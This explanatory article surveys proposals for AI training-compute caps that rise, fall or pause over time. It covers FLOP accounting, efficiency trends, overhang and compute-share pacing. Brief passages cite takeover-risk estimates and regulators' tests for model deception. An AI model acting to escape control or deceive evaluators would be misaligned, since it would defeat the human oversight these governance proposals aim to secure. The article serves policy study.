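# Treaty and policy proposals for AI compute limits that change over time

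## What a compute limit is and why its level would have to change

A compute limit is a rule that restricts how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI model. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, as the model processes data, and this is how the model acquires its abilities. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips running for months. Between 2023 and 2025, advocacy groups and researchers drafted treaties and policy plans that would cap the computing power used for training. They mainly feared that ever larger training runs would produce superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knew how to control it. The plans differ in how the cap would change. Some would raise it on a set schedule, some would lower it as training methods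 improved, and some would halt large runs until stated conditions were met. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had suggested in 2023 that leading developers might agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows.

### What the limit counts

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. The total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute. Chip makers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion steps, and a run of 10^26 takes a hundred times as many.

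Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training, on a large and varied body of data, gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then improves it at particular tasks and shapes how it behaves. Running the finished model for users is called inference and does not count as training. No agreed standard defines what to include in a model's total training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and post-training, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

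### Why compute

Ideally a treaty would limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can know a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain them, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Training compute, however, can be calculated before training starts, from the size of the model and the quantity of data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run, so it is hard for a developer to exceed a limit by accident.

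Compute also depends on physical objects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that inspectors could verify a limit because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier work needs thousands of them. MIRI calculates that a small stock of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Because of the expense, hobbyists, academics and small companies rarely come near the amounts of compute that would be restricted, so the law would not affect most people.

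Compute and ability are linked, but only loosely. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, falls quite smoothly as training compute rises. Useful abilities improve less smoothly. The early, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and the scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The scaling laws also hold only while methods and data quality stay fixed. When those improve, the same number of FLOP yields a better model, which causes most of the difficulty with fixed limits.

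### Caps and reporting thresholds

Lawmakers can use a number of FLOP as a compute cap, which forbids training above it. They can also use it as a reporting threshold, which permits training above it but requires the developer to take steps such as notifying an authority or testing the model.

The laws so far use reporting thresholds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, contained the first, and the AI Act followed in 2024. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set theirs at 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as a filter for picking out models for closer scrutiny, and recommends pairing them with a way to update the number.

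A treaty can ban the largest training runs and regulate smaller ones. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require advance approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and impose no duties below that. Setting the threshold at the wrong level does more harm in a ban than in a reporting rule. A reporting threshold set too low produces paperwork, while a cap set too low would, as MIRI concedes, forgo a great deal of value. A cap set too high could allow the kind of system the treaty is meant to prevent.

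### Where 10^24 FLOP stands among real models

The figure of 10^24 recurs in these proposals, and the estimates below show what it would have ruled out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates the training compute of published models from hardware and running time where developers disclose them, and from test scores where they do not. The estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure for the one 2026 model, nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, comes from the *New York Times*, as relayed in a newsletter by Parekh (2026), *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*.

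| Model and year of release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^24 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 (2024) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 | MIRI |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 | MIRI |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 | Epoch AI |
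| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | nearly 1,000 | Parekh |

A cap at 10^24 would therefore sit well below the frontier. In 2023 it would have blocked GPT-4, which used about twenty times as much compute. It would also have blocked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with freely released weights, though both exceeded the cap by much less. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs around a million dollars, which a great many organisations could afford.

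### Two trends that move the meaning of a number

Developers use more compute every year. When most of the proposals appeared, the training compute of notable and frontier models was estimated to have grown by a factor of 4 to 5 per year between 2010 and May 2024. The pace has held, with Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, giving a factor of 5 per year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a plausible range of 4 to 6 per year.

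Training compute does not rise with every new model. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted its focus to post-training and, under commercial pressure, probably did not want to spend the time and compute needed to scale post-training further. Epoch AI expected the dip to be brief, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra supports that.

This growth means that a fixed reporting threshold written for a few exceptional models soon covers many. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

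Meanwhile, algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data, has reduced the training compute a model needs to reach a given ability. The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who in 2024 compared the performance of 231 language models with their dates and sizes. MIRI summarises the result as the compute needed for a given ability falling by a factor of about 3 each year. On that estimate, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train one year would take 3 × 10^24 the next and 10^24 the year after.

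Later work mostly suggests a faster rate, though estimates differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put many tests of AI models on a common scale and got estimates higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. When the published figure was still 3, MIRI thought the recent trend looked much faster.

A September 2026 experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a lower figure. It trained small models using combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or a little under 2-fold a year. But the largest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth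 of the proposed cap, and some improvements give large gains only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a design that saves about 10 per cent of the compute on a run of 10^20 FLOP might cut the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Small experiments can miss such gains, and this one also leaves out any improvements that companies have not published.

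The companies released some of that in late 2026. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this is not a sevenfold rise in algorithmic progress. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, together with larger runs. If so, the faster fall is partly catching up, and projecting it forward would be a mistake.

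Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. This makes it harder to write a threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, included the company's loss curve. According to 机器之心, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithmic progress and thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

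Anthropic disclosed that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, but its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong thread that backslashN (2026) began in *backslashN's Shortform*. Even so, the disclosure shows that laws with a threshold of 10^26 can miss strong models. Anthropic has therefore recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes its recommendation more credible.

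Over time, a fixed compute limit becomes too strict in some ways and too loose in others. As training runs grow, a fixed reporting threshold covers more models than its drafters intended. As methods improve, capable models can also be trained with too little compute to reach it. A fixed cap increasingly restricts developers, who would otherwise train ever larger models, yet the models it permits get better every year.

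### Effective compute

A short formula captures the second of these effects. Let C(t) be the cap in year t, and let a be the factor by which efficiency improves each year. The effective compute that the cap allows is then

E(t) = C(t) × a^t

measured in FLOP as they counted in the starting year. Take a cap fixed at 10^24 and a = 3. After one year a developer at the cap can do what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, and after two years what took 9 × 10^24. With a starting year of 2025, permitted runs would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months and gpt-oss-120B within 18. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, so a good part of this drift would happen before the cap bound anyone.

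The result is very sensitive to *a*. Over two years, effective compute is multiplied by 4 if *a* is 2, by 9 if it is 3, and by 25 if it is 5, and the estimates above span most of that range. Given Davidson's point about scale, *a* is also not really a single number. It partly depends on compute itself, because developers use a lot of compute for experiments, which a cap on individual training runs does not limit. The formula is best used as a guide to direction and rough size.

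If the cap changes by a factor of r each year, effective compute changes by a factor of r × a. With no cap and the historical rates of 5 and 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

A rising limit has r above 1. If the cap doubles every year and a is 3, effective compute still grows sixfold a year, so such a limit slows frontier AI development but doesn't stop it. One reason to accept that growth is concern about compute overhang, in which idle computing capacity could produce a sudden jump in AI ability once a limit ends.

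A falling limit has r below 1, and r must equal 1/a to keep effective compute constant. With a = 3, the cap would drop from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Setting r this way requires an estimate of a, and if that estimate is too low, capabilities can slowly rise under a cap that looks strict. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers adopt common limits based on loss. Such limits would avoid some of the estimation, because a better pre-training method directly lowers the loss, but they would miss whatever post-training adds.

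A conditional pause stops large training runs until a condition is met, such as researchers showing that they know how to control the resulting systems. The end date is unknown, and so is t. Efficiency keeps compounding during the pause unless the agreement also restricts research into better methods, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. With a = 3 and no such restriction, a training run of a given size after a three-year pause would be equivalent to one 27 times as large on the day the pause began.

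## Limits that rise on a schedule

In July 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, proposed a compute cap that would rise slightly every day. With a three-year pause, by contrast, developers could start using three years of better methods on the day it ended, along with any chips they had bought in the meantime. Dalrymple's *Compute Thresholds*, a short list of draft rules posted to a forum for AI safety researchers, was meant to prevent a "lab leak", an accident in which a dangerous model does harm while its developer is still training it.

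### Two thresholds and a board of experts

The rules set two thresholds for training compute. Above the Frontier threshold, a developer may train a model only while inspectors watch. Above the higher Horizon threshold, nobody may train a model without getting an exception. Compute used for any earlier models that the new one builds on counts toward both thresholds.

The inspectors would work for governments or an international body and could have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They would test the model for dangerous abilities at several points during training, using a fixed fraction of the run's compute. If they saw the model becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, they could halt the run at once, and the developer could appeal. Dalrymple wanted inspectors to judge the precautions against written standards on subjects such as cybersecurity, but admitted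 that most of these standards had not been written yet. For runs below the Frontier threshold, testing could wait until after training, provided the model's outputs did not reach people or vulnerable computer systems before then.

Both thresholds rise a little every calendar day, on a published schedule. A neutral international board of experts can vote to lower them when someone discovers a way to train models with less compute. Dalrymple wanted this process to be very fast but still legally formal. A developer can get an exception to the Horizon threshold only if a supermajority of the board finds the case for its safety mechanisms convincing and the representatives of every state in the agreement then consent.

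Under these voting rules, the limit rises by default. A single government can block an exception but can't stop the schedule, and both thresholds keep rising if the board is deadlocked. Dalrymple didn't say how large a majority the board would need for a cut. The board would also have to hear about a discovery before it could react, and companies tend to keep their best training methods secret.

### What a yearly doubling would do

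Dalrymple gave neither a starting level nor a rate. If, hypothetically, the Horizon threshold doubled every year, it would rise by about 0.19 per cent a day, or 6 per cent a month. With 3-fold yearly efficiency gains, effective compute would then grow 6-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the yearly efficiency gain at about 3.5-fold, based partly on how the length of tasks that models can complete varies with training compute in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. At that rate, effective compute would grow 7-fold a year.

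Capping the yearly growth of effective compute at 6-fold, down from 15-fold, is a milder restriction than it looks. A tenfold increase takes about 10 months without the cap and a little over 15 months with it. That is only about 50% longer, although developers would have to cut the yearly growth of their largest training runs from 5-fold to 2-fold.

The board's power to lower the thresholds could further slow growth in effective compute. If someone found a method that halved the compute needed for a given ability, the board would have to halve both thresholds to compensate, returning them to their level a year earlier. But much algorithmic progress may come from many small improvements in data and methods, each too small to prompt a vote. To offset a 3-fold yearly gain, the board would have to divide the thresholds by 3 every year, in addition to the scheduled doubling. The cap would then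 fall by a third each year, and effective compute would still double.

### The overhang argument

Dalrymple argued that the daily rise avoids a sudden jump in AI ability at the end of a pause. This is the overhang argument. While a cap is in force, companies keep buying chips to serve customers, but they can't use many of them for any one training run. When the cap ends, they can immediately start training a model far larger than any that researchers have studied.

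Suppose the largest possible run would grow 5-fold a year without a cap. If a cap stays fixed for two years and then ends, developers can jump to runs 25 times as large. If the cap doubles each year instead, it reaches 4 times its starting level, leaving a jump of about 6-fold. The gap still widens by a factor of 2.5 every year. To keep it from widening, the cap would have to rise as fast as companies add compute, and then it would not restrict anyone. A slow daily rise therefore shrinks the overhang but doesn't eliminate it. However, such a schedule has no end date, so the jump comes only if governments abandon the agreement.

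Training runs could grow quickly once a cap ended. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, developers whose total compute grows more slowly could still enlarge their training runs 5-fold a year for another one to two years by moving a larger fraction of their chips to training. A developer could move chips in the same way on the day a cap ended, though taking them away from paying customers would cost money.

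Other considerations weaken the overhang argument. Companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips, so the stock of chips would probably grow more slowly under a cap than without one. A large training run also takes months, which gives governments some time to respond. Governments could also end a pause gradually, for example by halting large runs completely for two years and then raising the limit in small steps. The argument is therefore more useful for deciding how to end a pause than whether to have one.

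*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if Plan A collapsed. Plan A is a deal between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both countries would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep building chips and data centres. The world's stock of compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day if it broke down in 2040 (roughly 600 times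 faster).

Those figures rest on a rule of thumb that nobody can test across a 10,000-fold range, so the 2040 figure in particular is unreliable. Their direction is more reliable, and it matters for Dalrymple's plan too, because a cap on individual training runs doesn't stop anyone from accumulating chips. Fear of a rival's sudden breakout could also destabilize the agreement by tempting each side to break it first.

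How much an overhang matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. An overhang does much more harm if the risk is only 10 per cent and a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion. People who are very pessimistic about the default path therefore have less reason to fear a large overhang than people who are moderately worried.

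The AI Futures Project knew of the problem and proposed that each country put its data centres where the other could destroy them if it detected a violation. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or join the race and keep them. Forethought leans towards the opposite plan of banning new chip factories and data centres first and letting AI abilities grow slowly through better software. Governments could later switch to adding hardware, but they would find it very hard to scrap existing hardware. Forethought still isn't sure which approach is better, because software is easier to steal than data centres, and very large models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small, efficient ones without it.

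### A limit that steps up each January

A second plan would raise the limit once a year instead of every day. Larks, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, published *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* on 12 January 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Larks thought that rushing to superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe, but that stopping indefinitely was unacceptable. Larks also thought that safety researchers needed to work on models close to the newest. The plan assumes that progress is smooth enough for tests designed for one generation of models to work on the next.

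Before training starts, each company registers a plan with the regulator, stating how it expects the model to behave and what would make the company stop the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run. It treats all models submitted by 30 June as arriving at the same time, and later submissions join a queue. The regulator spends the second half of the year testing the models, perhaps with some secret tests. It might also let competitors look for unsafe behaviour, since a company that has fixed a flaw in its own model has an incentive to expose the same flaw in a rival's.

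On 31 December the regulator approves for sale every model that behaved as expected and showed no sign of deception or other unsafe behaviour. Safety researchers then have a year to study these models and design new tests. If no model passes, the next increase is delayed until one does. Companies can use their approved models more or less as they like. The regulator also stops overseeing training runs of the size used two to three generations earlier.

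Under a common deadline, a company that finishes training in February can't start selling any earlier than one that finishes in June, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. A daily rise does reward speed, because a model that takes a long time to train is small compared with those that rivals started later, under a higher limit. But it also makes each model only slightly larger than the one before, so tests designed for the earlier model are more likely to work on the later one.

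The plan is weaker than Dalrymple's during training, because the regulator sees a model only when the company submits it. Larks acknowledges that the plan doesn't directly regulate dangerous behaviour before then.

Larks expected companies to comply because they would want to sell their models in the United States. Drug companies often abandon a drug that the American regulator won't approve, even if their own country's regulator would, because the American market is so profitable. Frontier training is also very expensive, so Larks thought it would be foolish to pay for a run without access to American customers. Larks left open how large each yearly step should be, describing the choice as a trade-off between safety on one side and usefulness and compliance on the other.

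### What happens to the old sizes

The rule that frees older sizes would allow models more effective than the ones people have already lived with, because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of compute. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, as assumed earlier, then two years after the regulator tested the first models of a certain size, anyone could train a new model of that size that was about 9 times as effective.

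This could even exceed the newest approved models. The table shows a hypothetical schedule in which the size limit doubles each year, with all values relative to the first year.

| Year | Size limit | Efficiency of methods | Effective compute at the limit | Effective compute at the first year's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 27 | 216 | 27 |

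At the start of year 3, the best approved models are those from year 2, with an effective compute of 6. If the regulator then lets developers train at the year 1 size without oversight, they can reach 9. This happens whenever the limit's yearly increase is smaller than the yearly gain in efficiency, so a cautious schedule makes the problem worse. Waiting a third generation fixes it in this example, because the year 1 size would reach 27 in year 4, when the best approved models would be at 36. Larks left open whether to wait two or three generations, but the choice matters a great deal. The real figures for small models would be lower, since some improvements help only very large runs.

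### Objections from readers

Several readers of *Rolling Thresholds* worried about progress that doesn't need more compute. One strongly disagreed with its picture of training costs and danger. Larks took them to mean that dangerous advances could come from better algorithms using little compute, and that such algorithms easily leak or get stolen. Larks accepted both points but still defended the plan, because a regulator can measure total compute and run tests agreed on beforehand, whereas Larks wouldn't trust it to recognise an important new algorithm. Algorithms also lack the natural scale that compute offers for setting a limit. This is a fair defence of regulating compute first, but it leaves algorithmic advances unregulated. Larks had also listed as a potential problem that the plan might encourage these advances by making algorithms the main way to get ahead.

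The critic replied that they also did not trust current governments to enforce anything much more complex than compute rules and export controls. They suggested that developers sign voluntary contracts to inspect one another, and cited Sky-T1, a cheaply trained reasoning model, as evidence that compute thresholds are unreliable.

Another reader pointed out that a company that discovered a much better algorithm might train a powerful model for internal use, with no intention of submitting it for approval. It could use the model for its own research, or to do existing work with a tenth or a hundredth of the resources. The plan's main penalty is losing the right to sell, which would do little to deter a company that expects to gain more from using a model than from selling it. Registration and the size limit would still apply to large runs, but someone would have to check what was happening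 inside the company, and Larks didn't propose inspectors.

The same reader expected the regulator to stop approving any models as they approached superintelligence, since every model would by then be at least somewhat dangerous. Larks had tried to guard against this by requiring the regulator to keep to the timetable, and thought that a company would at worst be delayed because old sizes eventually become free. That protects a single company that the regulator treats unfairly. But if the regulator rejects every company, the next size step never comes, no new generation begins and the existing sizes never become old enough to be free, so the scheduled limit becomes an indefinite pause.

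A more sympathetic reader thought the details mattered less than finding an authority willing to enforce any such plan. Larks agreed that political will was a big issue, but had heard people say they didn't know what to push for, and wanted to give them something less destructive than a total pause.

### Limiting shares of compute

By 2026 the discussion had moved from capping training runs to "pacing", which means influencing when AI reaches a given level of ability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, and prefers pacing because it lets governments choose a speed. He also complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026), one of the more concrete attempts to explain it, lists four options for American developers, roughly in order of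 difficulty.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause on training. The government could require companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers, which would leave none for training.

Another option would divide the compute, with at least 70 per cent going to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving about 5 per cent for making models more capable. Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and companies would have a reason to blur the distinction, so the AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The safety minimum might start at 5 per cent and rise once the publication rules seemed to work. Outside auditors with extensive access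 would check the figures, and the government would adjust the shares according to how fast models were improving.

Instead of these compute shares, the government could restrict which models companies use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit also changes over time, because each new model becomes available for research nine months after its training ends, but the limit has no fixed level. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, it slows progress less than the compute shares do at low levels of AI ability and more at high levels.

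The fourth option, which the group considers the best if done well, limits risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below, say, 1 per cent a month. In the group's illustrative example, full-speed development would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and this rule would reduce that to about 40 per cent. The group admits that even 1 per cent a month is an enormous risk to permit, and that assessors would face pressure from companies and perhaps from governments.

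The compute shares differ from a rising cap in two main ways. They cover experiments as well as training runs, so they should also slow algorithmic progress. They also set no fixed limit in FLOP, so a company that doubles its compute is allowed to double the amount it uses for capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research with a constant 5 per cent share would likewise get twice as much compute if the total doubled in six months.

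The shares therefore also act as a rising limit, and how fast it rises depends on how many chips companies buy. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that normally uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that a company's safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, so the project's rule effectively leaves 10 per cent, a fivefold cut at first. If compute doubles every six months, the company would return to its original amount of capability research after about 14 months. It would still be well behind where it would have been without the rule. In Gan's main scenario, the speed of research varies with the square root of compute, so a fivefold cut slows it to about 45 per cent of the uncapped pace.

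Gan also asks where the compute for extra safety research should come from. If it comes from customers, they lose services now, while taking it from capability research delays better models. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan finds that taking compute from capability research is the smaller loss in that case. This supports the AI Futures Project's choice, but Gan's risk estimates start from the group's own example, so they can't independently confirm that the choice is right.

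Fixed shares have the same weakness as a calendar because neither adjusts to danger. The AI Futures Project says that most of the extra time would come while AI's abilities are still fairly low, when it is least valuable. The group is confident that strict pacing should start roughly when companies would rather lose all their human programmers than their AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but all want at least a moderate trial immediately.

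A limit that binds only American companies can't last indefinitely. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the US, but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because it learns so much from American models. Parrack (2026) is less worried in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. An international agreement could last much longer, but a larger overhang would build up.

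The group returned to the subject in November. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argued that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs a trustworthy account of how companies use their chips, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) then proposed limiting capability research to 15 per cent of compute, compared with 64 per cent in their example of an unrestricted company. They roughly estimate that starting the limit in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up a more durable agreement.

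Under their plan, companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. According to the proposal's website, the error could be kept to about 6 per cent, even if companies try hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the error is tolerable under a 15 per cent limit but larger than the entire 5 per cent that the August plan would have left for capability research.

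## Limits that fall as training becomes more efficient

A rising limit only slows the improvement of the best models. To prevent any improvement, the limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, brought the idea of a falling limit to a wide readership in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

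In a single sentence, he proposed that governments put a ceiling on the compute anyone may use for training and "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He gave no starting level or rate, and didn't say who would decide on each cut. The stated purpose does imply a rate, though, because to compensate exactly, governments would have to divide the ceiling each year by the factor by which training efficiency improved.

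Most of his other demands concern enforcement. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and be willing to bomb a data centre that a country outside the agreement was building. He didn't propose restricting research into better training methods, which is an important omission. Two days later he added that he didn't expect governments to adopt the plan.

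### An open letter and a draft treaty

The idea next appeared, with many more supporters, in an open letter calling for an international AI treaty. A group of researchers and executives published the letter on 30 October 2023, two days before the first global summit on AI safety opened in Britain. Tolga Bilge, a forecaster and mathematics student, led the effort. According to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), the signatories included the AI researcher and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese AI governance expert Yi Zeng, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Anthropic's board.

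The letter's signatories wanted international thresholds on the compute used to train any one model, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improved. The letter did not specify the starting level, the rate of reduction or the procedure. The proposed treaty would also create a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and a commission to monitor compliance. It would offer countries access to models with safely limited abilities so that they had less reason to race. The signatories hoped governments would form a working group at the summit to draft a blueprint.

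Readers of the letter couldn't be sure what "threshold" meant. Loppukilpailija (2023) shared it on LessWrong in *Urging an International AI Treaty*, which drew two comments. One reader assumed that a threshold was a maximum that nobody could exceed, but asked whether it might mean something else. The other commenter replied only that they interpreted it the same way.

The press release calls the thresholds "limits", which supports reading them as a ban. But in the same release, Bengio asks companies building systems above some level of compute to show that the systems are safe, which implies that they could go ahead if they did so. The difference matters more as the threshold falls and covers more systems, since someone could easily sign in favour of testing them all and still oppose banning them.

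Most of the praise on record comes from people who signed the letter. Marcus said no letter was perfect but loved that this one called for concrete action. Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, thought an AI treaty was feasible and said only political will was missing.

Bilge was also the lead author of a more detailed blueprint, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes its two compute limits. Only an international body, the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper limit is slightly above GPT-4's estimated training compute. The treaty would also set up an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

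TAISC therefore gives the starting levels that Yudkowsky and the letter did not. Scholefield and colleagues do not say how fast those levels would fall, although they note that proposals of this kind generally expect periodic revision. Revision matters because efficiency gains could close the gap between the two levels. The laboratory may use 250 times as much compute as anyone else, but if training efficiency improves 3-fold a year and both limits stay fixed, companies that stay below 10^23 FLOP could match the laboratory's original best model after about five years.

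Proposals differ on how often to revise the limit. In their 2023 draft treaty, Miotti and Wasil proposed a review at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Heim and Koessler that thresholds may need revising every couple of months. If training efficiency triples each year, a cut every two months would need to be about 17 per cent to keep pace. With only yearly cuts, the capability allowed under the cap would triple between them.

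### How far the cap would have to fall

To hold effective compute constant, a cap that starts at C₀ must after t years be down to

C(t) = C₀ / a^t

where a is again the yearly gain in efficiency. With C₀ at 10^24 FLOP and a = 3, the cap is about 4 × 10^21 after five years. After a little over four years it passes 10^22, the level below which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require no approval at all. MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 H100 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP implies that one H100 can do about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A single chip could therefore complete a run at the five-year cap in about seven weeks.

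Inspectors would also have to look at ever smaller groups of chips. A treaty might let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, because so few chips would take too long to train a dangerous model. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, 16 chips can do in the second year what took 48 in the first. To stay equally strict, the limit must also fall 3-fold a year, reaching a single chip in about two and a half years.

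The cost of reaching a fixed ability falls even faster, because chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together with the 3-fold gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost nearly 4-fold a year. At these rates, matching MIRI's million-dollar run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1,100 after five years, so the cap would by then affect hobbyists and universities as well.

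### Faster estimates

The 3-fold figure comes from models released up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists other estimates close to it, including a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Several recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6-fold a year. For the most efficient models, its estimate is 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study behind the 3-fold figure, now guesses about 10-fold when post-training is included. He gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

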